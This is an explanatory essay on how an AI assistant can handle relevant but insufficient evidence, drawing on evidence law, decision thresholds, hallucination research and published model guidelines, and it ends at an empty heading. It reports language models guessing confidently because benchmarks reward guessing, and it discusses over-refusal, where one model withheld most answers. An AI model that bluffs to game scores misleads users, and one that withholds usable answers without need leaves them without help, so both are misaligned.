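# How an AI assistant should answer when its evidence is relevant but insufficient

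## What it means for evidence to be relevant but insufficient

Evidence is relevant but insufficient when it bears on a question without settling it. The documents, photographs and search results that people give an AI assistant are often like this. Lawyers and philosophers of science faced the same problem long before computer scientists did, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

Suppose someone sends a photo of a pill bottle and asks which drug it holds, because they want to take two tablets tonight. The label is blurred except for the last few letters of the name. The household owns six drugs in bottles of that kind, all equally likely, so a blind guess would be right one time in six. Only two of the six names end in those letters, so the best guess now has a 1/2 probability of being right. The photo is relevant because it triples the chance of a right answer, but it is insufficient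 because a 1/2 chance of being wrong is too high for someone about to take the tablets.

### Relevance

The definition of relevance in American evidence law fits the photo well. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The bar is deliberately low. The rule's advisory committee quoted a legal treatise in its notes: "A brick is not a wall." According to a Hawaii State Legislature commentary on that state's version of the rule, the question of sufficiency comes later, when all the evidence is in.

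The likelihood ratio is also a measure of relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains it with a bloodstain. The blood at a crime scene is type A, and so is the blood of the accused and of half the suspect population. The probability of finding type A is 1 if the accused is guilty and 0.5 if the accused is innocent, so the ratio is 2. Any ratio other than 1 makes the evidence relevant.

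For the pill bottle, let A be one of the two surviving drugs. If the bottle holds A, the visible letters are certain to match. If it holds one of the other five drugs, they match in one case out of five, so the ratio is 5. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds before the evidence (1 to 5) by this ratio, which gives even odds, or a probability of 1/2. For each of the four drugs whose names end differently, the ratio is 0, so the photo rules them out. The same photo is sufficient for someone who only wanted to know whether the bottle holds one of those four, because both relevance and sufficiency depend on the question.

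### Sufficiency

Evidence is sufficient when it supports a definite answer strongly enough for the answer's intended use. The threshold therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) points out that we demand a very high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

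The legal scholar Kaplan turned this idea into a formula for criminal trials in 1968, and it carries over to the bottle. Let *p* be the probability that the best guess is right, *W* the cost of naming the wrong drug, and *M* the cost of staying silent when the guess would have been right. Silence has an expected cost of *pM*, and answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Answering is the cheaper choice when

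*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*/*W*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a wrong name is nineteen times as bad as silence, the threshold is 0.95, which writers on criminal law sometimes assume for "beyond reasonable doubt" (courts decline to give a number). The photo gives a probability of only 1/2, far below 0.95. But if the user only wants to know which shelf to put the bottle on, and a wrong shelf is half as bad as no suggestion, the threshold drops to 1/3 and the photo is sufficient.

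The philosopher Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner about whether the person who weighs the evidence should also set the threshold. Jeffrey argued that a scientist's proper task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to accept or reject them. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that Rudner's later defenders have failed to refute Jeffrey. Whoever is right about scientists, an assistant that names a single drug has in effect applied some threshold, even if nobody chose it.

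Evidence may be insufficient even when it makes a conclusion highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prison yard in which 24 of 25 prisoners kill a guard and the other refuses to take part. Prosecutors pick one of the 25 at random. The probability of guilt is 0.96, yet most people agree that the court must acquit because it has heard no evidence specific to that prisoner. One explanation draws on Keynes, who in 1921 distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence, which is roughly how much evidence there is.

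The bottle example can be changed to resemble the prison yard example. Suppose the label is completely illegible, but 96 of every 100 bottles in the storeroom hold the same drug. A guess that this bottle holds that drug is very likely right, but it owes nothing to the photo. Language models can likewise answer from what was typical in their training text. Researchers therefore often check whether the supplied material supports a statement, as well as whether the statement is true. A statement without that support is an unsupported claim, even if it is correct.

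### Sufficient context

Much of the recent research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages as input. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that the search always returns its closest matches, so the model receives passages even when the collection does not contain the answer.

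*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of sufficient context. A question has sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the supplied passages. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location.

Read literally, that is too generous, because the blurred label makes two answers plausible. A further condition closes the gap: where the context allows several answers, it must also contain enough to choose between them. Their example is the question "What country does Ali live in?" with the context "Ali lives in Paris". This is insufficient, since there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. Add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, and the context becomes sufficient. (Strictly, a Texan on holiday could take that train. Joren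 and colleagues call the French reading "almost certain", so even their yes-or-no test has a threshold hidden in it, though not one that moves with the stakes.)

Joren and colleagues' test checks whether the context yields some answer, correct or not. An older approach, entailment, checks whether the context implies a known correct answer. Because the newer test doesn't need a known answer, a system can run it while a user is waiting and nobody yet knows the truth. But this means sufficient context can be wrong, as when a passage plainly states the wrong birthplace.

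People who build search systems mostly use "relevant" to mean "on the same topic", which causes trouble here. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) ask which famous laboratory housed room 404, which their question says gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. They pair the question with a passage on what a 404 error is and how mistyped addresses cause it, and they call the passage very relevant but insufficient. By the legal definition it is barely relevant, since it makes no laboratory more likely than any other. The blurred label, by contrast, does narrow the answer, which makes it much more tempting to guess the rest.

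### How evidence falls short

Sometimes the material covers only part of the question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires, and whether a certain grade average is high enough. The assistant's reference material covers the degree and the English score but not grades.

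Evidence can also be too coarse to answer the question. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of asking which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The retrieved passage names hyperlipidemia, a family of diseases, but the expected answer is one member of that family, familial hyperlipidemia. The passage narrows the possible answers without identifying the right one. Rayeed and colleagues checked 3,444 known links between drugs and diseases against Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts. The text named the exact disease for 22.5% of the links and only its family for another 13.3%.

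When a question depends on several linked facts, relevant evidence can be insufficient because one of those facts is missing. Chen and colleagues ask when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage identifies the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another reports an award for the film. Both passages are relevant, but neither includes his birth year.

Evidence can also be insufficient because the question is ambiguous. Joren and colleagues note that "Who is the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*?" has no single answer if the context lists a large cast. But they count the context as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" when it mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. The context answers that question whichever Mia the user meant.

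Evidence also goes out of date. Rashtchian and Juan observe that United States law requires food labels to declare nine allergens, and that sesame joined the list only in 2023. A page from 2022 would therefore list only eight allergens.

Finally, sources can conflict, as when one trial finds that a treatment works and another finds no effect. Researchers disagree on how to classify such cases. Joren and colleagues count contradictory context as insufficient. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs models not to withhold an answer merely because sources disagree. It separates conflicts due to outdated information from those due to misinformation or to opposing opinions and findings. This approach seems better, at least when the user would be content to hear that the trials disagree.

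### No evidence and false evidence

A photo of a blank wall leaves the probability of each of the six drugs at 1/6. This is absence of evidence, which is much easier to spot than insufficient evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) argue in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that fact-checking datasets blur the two. The label "not enough information" can be applied to an empty evidence field, a passage about something else, or a closely related passage that stops just short of the claim. Only the last requires judgment about what the evidence establishes. Qiu and colleagues add that a claim can be true even when the available evidence fails to settle it. For example, the drug could be drug A even if the text on its label doesn't show that it is.

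False evidence is the opposite case. Suppose the pharmacy put the wrong label on the bottle. A sharp photo of the label then points to one drug with near certainty, but it is the wrong drug. The assistant can detect the error only with information from outside the photo, such as what the tablets should look like.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested small language models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages. With an explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. These answers are hard to call a failure to notice insufficient evidence, because such a passage supplies an answer by Joren and colleagues' definition.

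### Four responses

Abstention means giving no definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A hedge is wording that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "probably" or "I think". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, counts expressions of uncertainty as a form of abstention and classes "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Mohammadi's scoring rules count a very similar sentence as a claim, because the hedge does not cancel what follows it. The narrower definition of abstention is more practical for the bottle, because "it's probably drug A" is a hedged answer that a user may well act on.

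An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are true. Calibration doesn't make evidence sufficient, so an assistant that correctly puts its guess about the bottle at 50% still should not recommend a dose.

For a system that sometimes abstains, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right has 60% coverage and 90% selective accuracy.

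The assistant has four broad options for responding to the blurred label. It can withhold the answer, saying that it can't identify the drug without naming any candidates. It can name one drug and say that the chance of being right is about one in two. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from errors such as wrong medication dosages. It can answer the supported part and say what remains unknown, explaining that the bottle holds one of two drugs but that it can't tell which from the legible letters. Or it can get more evidence first by asking for a sharper photo or the marking stamped on the tablets.

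## The case for withholding the answer

The argument for withholding the answer is that readers can't tell a guess from a finding, so they can't discount the guess. "This is drug A" reads the same whether the assistant read the whole label or picked one of the two names that fit. The assistant therefore has to judge its own evidence, and should answer only when that evidence meets a set threshold.

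For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and a reader could not have told from the wording.

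### The knowledge norm

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that one rule governs assertion: assert something only if you know it. The rule fits the way people talk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, people can respond to almost any flat statement with "How do you know?", even when the speaker never mentioned knowing. The speaker can't dismiss the question by replying "I never claimed that I knew". A speaker who answers "I think so" or "probably" has retreated to a weaker claim.

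Williamson also argues from lotteries. Suppose a friend holds one of a million tickets, and the winner has been drawn but not announced. It would be improper to tell the friend "Your ticket didn't win" based only on the odds, even though the statement is almost certainly true. High probability doesn't seem to be enough to justify a flat assertion.

Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that the rule has important supporters but remains controversial, and argues in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries* that it is mistaken. Rival accounts require only that the statement be true, or that the speaker believe it or have good reason to. Kvanvig adds that all sides agree such norms can be overridden when a life is at stake. If a child has swallowed the tablets and a doctor must choose a treatment now, a guess between two drugs may be well worth having.

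A bigger problem is that the knowledge norm alone doesn't support withholding. Williamson's rule covers what a speaker asserts, and "it's probably drug A" asserts only that drug A is probable, so an assistant that knows this can say it without breaking the rule. The case for withholding also needs the premise that readers treat a hedged guess much like an unhedged one. Kalai and colleagues rely on this premise when they say that it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers, particularly from users who disregard warnings. Whether many users do disregard them is a question for experiments.

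### The reject option

Statisticians also arrived at the idea of withholding an answer, while working on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered characters corrupted by worn printing or noisy equipment. The machine could name a character or reject it, and the designer decided in advance how bad each outcome was. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other under the best possible rule.

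The rule is that the machine finds the most probable character and rejects it if its probability is below a threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general form, which is to answer when the expected loss from the best available answer is lower than the loss from rejecting, and to reject when it is higher. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.25, a machine with probability *p* of being right should answer when 1 − *p* is below 0.25, or when *p* is above 0.75.

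Chow's rule and Williamson's conflict in the case of the storeroom where 96 of every 100 bottles hold the same drug. Under Chow's rule, with a threshold of 0.95, the assistant names the drug without reading the label. Williamson's rule forbids this because, as with the lottery ticket, a high probability isn't knowledge. An accurate 96% is equally useful to the person taking the tablets whether it comes from a stock count or a label, but "this is drug A" would lead them to think that the assistant had read the label. The assistant could satisfy both rules by giving the stock count as its reason. However, a language model that guesses from what was typical in its training text rarely has a count to give.

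El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) generalize the reject option in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. In their system, one function produces an answer and another decides whether to release it. In a later paper, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, the system outputs "I don't know" when it holds an answer back. Releasing fewer answers reduces coverage but can lower the error rate among those released.

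El-Yaniv and Wiener consider a system that must never be wrong. They assume error-free training examples and a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. Under these assumptions, the best strategy is to keep every candidate that fits the examples and answer only where all of them agree. The assistant reading the pill bottle follows the same strategy when it withholds an answer because two different names fit the visible letters.

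If the number of candidates is finite, such a system's coverage approaches 100% as examples accumulate, but if it is infinite, no coverage is guaranteed. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the system has to reject everything, even though its candidates are classifiers that just draw a straight boundary between two classes. They warn that aiming for very small risks can push the rejection rate to a level "unacceptable in many applications". These are worst cases, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove much better guarantees for some common kinds of data. Still, anyone who requires an assistant never to be wrong should expect it to answer very little.

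A designer who can't say how bad a refusal is compared with an error can instead limit the error rate and answer as many questions as that allows, or fix the share of questions to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches, including weighing refusals against errors, lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the questions by expected loss and answer those below a cut-off. The ranking matters more than the loss estimates themselves. A model that is overconfident across the board can still work well if it ranks the questions correctly, because the developer can find the cut-off by testing the model on questions with known answers.

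### Setting the bar

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint of the 2026 article, express the threshold as a marking scheme. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the chosen threshold. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

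by answering. This is positive when *p* is above *t*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *p* is below *t*. So answering pays only if the model's confidence is at least *t*, provided that the confidence is accurate.

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 0.75 threshold. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at 2/3, and the 2026 article gives 3.) The scheme is Kaplan's formula for criminal trials in another form, with the loss from silence, *M*, set to 1 and the loss from a wrong name, *W*, set to the penalty.

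The 2026 article mostly uses an equivalent version that is easier to understand. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns *t*. If *t* is 0.75, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is greater than 0.75.

Suppose a calibrated model faces ten questions, and its confidence in its best answers is 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. It answers them in that order and stops at some point. With a threshold of 0.75, the expected results are as follows.

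| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 | Right answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 89% | 2.2 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 50% | 85% | 2.0 | 4.25 |
| 7 | 70% | 76% | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| 10 | 100% | 62.5% | −5.0 | 6.25 |

The model scores highest by answering only the four questions above the threshold. Answering the fifth, at 0.7, lowers its score by 0.2 points, and answering all ten brings the score down to −5.

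In the row for seven answers, the average accuracy is 76%, above a bar of 0.75, but the score is almost zero. The average is that high only because the strong answers offset the weak ones. A developer who only capped the error rate at 25% would give these seven answers, and Franc and colleagues' exact solution would also answer the eighth question two times in seven. But the user who receives the answer with a confidence of 0.5 gets no benefit from someone else's answer at 0.95. If the purpose is to protect each reader from a guess, the bar has to apply to each answer rather than to the average.

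The last column ignores penalties and counts only right answers. By that measure, answering everything wins easily, with 6.25 against 3.55.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models count only correct answers. "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, compared with none if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

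Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6. They argue that models learn to guess because developers choose their data, methods and models partly by these scores.

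Accuracy scores can be very misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and gave no answer to 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and gave no answer to 63.2%. Of the two, o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI reports a similar pattern for these models and says that "errors are worse than abstentions".

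When the instructions told both models to guess freely, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. That gives a rough idea of what it had been holding back. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. This is probably the best evidence here that withholding does its job. (GPT-5-mini was still too bold for any threshold above. Even in its cautious mode, it was right on only about 43% of the questions that it answered.)

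The guesses originate in pretraining rather than grading. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would err on an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should make up at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

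Most of this concerns facts that a model recalls from training. Retrieval helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out in their preprint that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. An assistant faces this situation when the user asks for a specific disease and the retrieved passages name only a disease family.

### Stating the threshold in the test

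Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Some human exams have done something similar. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, and earlier versions of the American SAT took marks off for wrong answers and told candidates so. Researchers had penalized models' errors before, but mostly without stating the penalty in the question. A hidden penalty favors models that abstain often if it is high and models that guess often if it is low, so test designers can disagree about which penalty is fair. If the test states the penalty, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues want these instructions added to established benchmarks because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

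A February 2026 test had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer every SimpleQA question twice, then judge whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This check lowered accuracy for all four models, from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5 and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. When each error carried a penalty of 1, the check raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models used it to pick the better of their two answers.

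The results also show a weakness in the case for withholding. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. They abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. A threshold of 0.75 offers little protection if a model is right only half the time when its confidence is 0.75. Developers can try to correct this by rewarding abstention during training or by setting the threshold from measured results. Another difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that users in real conversations rarely state a confidence threshold, so the assistant has to infer one from what is at stake.

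### The objection that users would leave

GPT-5-mini gave no answer to more than 60% of SimpleQA questions. Few people would keep using an assistant that withheld answers this often, and those who left might switch to one that always answers. If they did, a high bar for answering would not protect them, because they would get guesses from the other assistant.

Part of the reply is that the marking scheme can take this cost into account. It treats "I don't know" as neutral, but a refusal that annoys the user has a cost of its own. Call that cost *c* and the penalty for an error *L*. Answering is then the better choice when

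*p* > (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3 points per error and half a point per refusal, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.625, and the model in the example should answer five questions instead of four. The objection lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it unless a refusal is as bad as an error.

The confidence an assistant needs before it answers can vary with the question. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. An assistant that required little confidence for trivia and a lot for questions about medicines would refuse much less often than one that required a lot for everything. SimpleQA is full of obscure questions, such as the years in which General Santa Anna was vice president, so the refusal rate should be lower in ordinary use than on that test. Judging by GPT-5-mini's results, most of the answers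 a cautious assistant withholds would have been wrong.

These replies don't fully answer the commercial worry. If readers can't tell a guess from a finding, they can't easily tell a careful assistant from a reckless one, but they will notice which one answers more questions. The premise that supports withholding therefore also suggests that the market, like the benchmarks, will reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues measured test scores, not whether people kept using the models, so their results don't settle how many users would leave an assistant that withholds answers.

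### The objection that a refusal wastes evidence

If a blurred photo rules out four of six possible drugs, an assistant that says only "I can't identify this drug" is telling the truth but leaving out useful information. The more the evidence narrows the question without settling it, the more a bare refusal leaves out. A strict rule against answering on insufficient evidence can also block correct answers, since models sometimes answer correctly even when the supplied passages are insufficient.

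Kalai and colleagues have a good reply in their 2025 preprint, where they briefly suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident. A model that can't support "September 30" as a date may still be able to support "sometime in autumn". With a threshold of 0.95, "it's drug A" fails because its probability is 1/2, but "it's one of these two drugs" passes because the household owns only six and the letters exclude the other four. The threshold now applies to each claim the assistant could make, rather than to the question as a whole.

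This keeps the threshold but gives up the bare refusal, except where no useful claim passes. It is also harder to mark, because the proposed scheme recognizes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The 2026 article calls this division "deliberately simple", and the scheme has no obvious score for an answer such as "one of these two".

One argument for a bare refusal is that a user who means to take the tablets tonight may settle on the more familiar of the two names and forget the other. This worry is fair when the user is about to act and a mistake could do serious harm. But after a bare refusal, a user determined to take the tablets anyway would be guessing among six drugs instead of two.

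## The case for answering and marking the uncertainty

The main argument for answering and marking the uncertainty is that the person asking usually knows what the answer is for, and the assistant often doesn't. The assistant therefore gives its best answer, says how confident it is, and lets that person decide whether the answer is reliable enough for their purpose.

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a tablespoon in Australia holds 20 milliliters, and the only other possibility is 15, the usual size elsewhere. One user is in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, so they should write down 20. Another user is a parent about to measure a child's medicine with a kitchen tablespoon. If a wrong dose is nineteen times as bad as a delay, the parent needs 95% confidence and should find a marked syringe instead. If the assistant answers "Probably 20 milliliters, but I'm only about 70% sure,"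 both users can make the right choice.

A fixed confidence threshold can't serve both the quiz player and the parent. At 0.75, the assistant would withhold an answer that the quiz player could have used. At 0.5, it would give the parent an unhedged answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong. Varying the threshold with the stakes may not help, because the two users may type exactly the same words.

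This is Jeffrey's position on scientists, applied to assistants. Rudner's argument against it has a practical counterpart here, because a stated probability can itself be wrong. If the assistant is right only 40% of the time when it says 70%, the parent may still be safe, but a reader who acts on anything at or above 60% will act on answers that are mostly wrong. The view therefore depends on the stated confidence being accurate, and also on readers taking notice of it.

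### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, under the heading "Express uncertainty", ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle whether to answer, because it gives only the order of the outcomes. A hedged answer ranks one place above no answer if it is right and one place below if it is wrong. How sure the model needs to be before answering therefore depends on how much better or worse those outcomes are than not answering. The table illustrates this with made-up values.

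| Outcome | Value if the reader heeds the hedge | Value if the reader ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −3 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −3 |

A reader who heeds the hedge loses a little when the answer is right, because checking takes time, but avoids much of the harm when it is wrong. For this reader, a hedged answer is better than silence when 0.8*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of being right, so *p* must be above about 0.56. Dropping the hedge is better only when *p* is above about 0.91. For a reader who ignores hedges, the model should stay silent unless *p* is above 0.75, the same threshold as if it could not hedge. The two views therefore disagree about whether to answer when *p* is between about 0.56 and 0.75, because they differ on how much harm a hedged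 wrong answer does.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The doubt should be more explicit when the model is less sure and when a mistake could do more harm. By this rule the parent needs a hedge and the quiz player doesn't, since the player would write down 20 anyway. But to apply the rule, the assistant again has to guess who is asking. When it can't tell, it should probably hedge, because without a hedge the parent could give a wrong dose, and the quiz player would only have to read a few extra words.

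OpenAI wants models to express doubt in conversational language unless the user or developer asks for percentages or confidence intervals. A model might say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has one that could well be wrong. It can also name the source of its doubt when that could matter, as in "If my sources are correct".

This default makes it harder for readers to set their own threshold. "I think" could mean 55% or 90%, so a reader who needs 75% confidence can't tell whether the answer meets it. A percentage would be clearer, but it suggests a precision that the model may not have. This objection is weaker the better calibrated the model is.

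In its worked examples, OpenAI faults a model for expressing too much doubt as well as too little. One example concerns MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a fixed string of letters and digits. The result for the word "hello" is all over the web, so a model can recall it. If the model gives the right string but adds "If I remember correctly", OpenAI marks the response as having minor issues. For the word "gremlin", whose result a model is unlikely to have memorized, OpenAI wants the model to say that it isn't sure and recommend a dedicated tool. Giving a wrong string breaks the guideline even if the model introduces it with "I believe", but giving it without the hedge is worse.

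In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should describe the reported reasons, suggest other possible ones, and add that neither company has confirmed them. Stating a motive as fact is a violation, and so is replying only that it's hard to say and all speculation. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI prefers round numbers or ranges. It accepts "over 100" or "100-150" as the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, but not "127".

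OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A larger revision on October 29, 2026 organized the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The revision also changed some defaults and retired most of the detailed guidance on style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The ranking and the default against percentages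 are best read as OpenAI's position in October 2025.

Models don't always follow the guidelines written for them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering every part of the *Model Spec* that concerns text. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response on a seven-point scale, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover everything from tone to dangerous requests, so they are weak evidence about hedging. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

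### What Anthropic asks of its models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should match its uncertainty to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where official scientific or government bodies disagree. It should admit when it doesn't know and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

Because the clause includes the words "or less", an assistant that is 95% sure and says "it might be" is misleading the reader, just as one that is 50% sure and says "it is" would be. Anthropic also wants Claude to generally avoid being deliberately vague, but notes that openly declining to answer needn't be vague. So Claude can say "I won't guess at the dose", but it shouldn't say "doses can vary depending on many factors" if it has a good idea of the dose and is only trying to avoid committing itself.

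Mowshowitz describes the *Model Spec* as rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character. On this subject, however, both companies want nearly the same behavior, with a model's wording reflecting how sure it is.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration error is one of two common measures of whether a model's confidence is accurate. To compute it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence. They find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

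The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average of

(*q* − *o*)²

where *q* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose three assistants give the same ten answers and differ only in the confidence they state. Each gets four of the five easier questions right and two of the five harder ones.

| Assistant | Confidence on easier questions | Confidence on harder questions | Calibration error | Brier score |
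|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.200 |

Assistant A is overconfident by 10 percentage points on the easier questions and by 20 on the harder ones, which gives a calibration error of 0.15. For its Brier score, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25 over ten answers, which gives a Brier score of 0.225.

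Assistant B has no calibration error, because it gives 60% confidence every time and six of its ten answers are right. Yet it has the worst Brier score, because its confidence doesn't help the reader tell better answers from worse ones. A reader who needs 75% confidence would have to discard all ten of B's answers but could use the five that C gives at 80%. Researchers usually report calibration error alongside other measures because an assistant can score perfectly on it and still be useless to such a reader.

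The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the assistant states *q*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. An assistant can't improve it by overstating or understating its confidence.

### Why a hedge on every sentence is useless

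An assistant that adds "I could be wrong" to every answer is like assistant B. The hedge is true, but the reader learns nothing from it about any particular answer.

If an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and hedges them all, a hedge is equally likely on right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader who sees a hedge should still put the chance of a right answer at 70%. If the assistant instead hedges 14 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, a hedge is four times as likely on a wrong answer. Only 37% of the 38 hedged answers are right, compared with 90% of the 62 unhedged ones. Both a hedge and its absence are then relevant evidence, in the sense of Rule 401, about whether an answer is right.

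Constant hedging also makes the warnings that matter easier to ignore. A parent who has seen "please verify this information" under a pancake recipe and a train timetable has little reason to heed it under a medicine dose. An assistant that adds this line to every answer has in effect stopped reporting its confidence, though developers may be tempted to add it because it seems to protect them from blame.

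### Whether the wording follows the confidence

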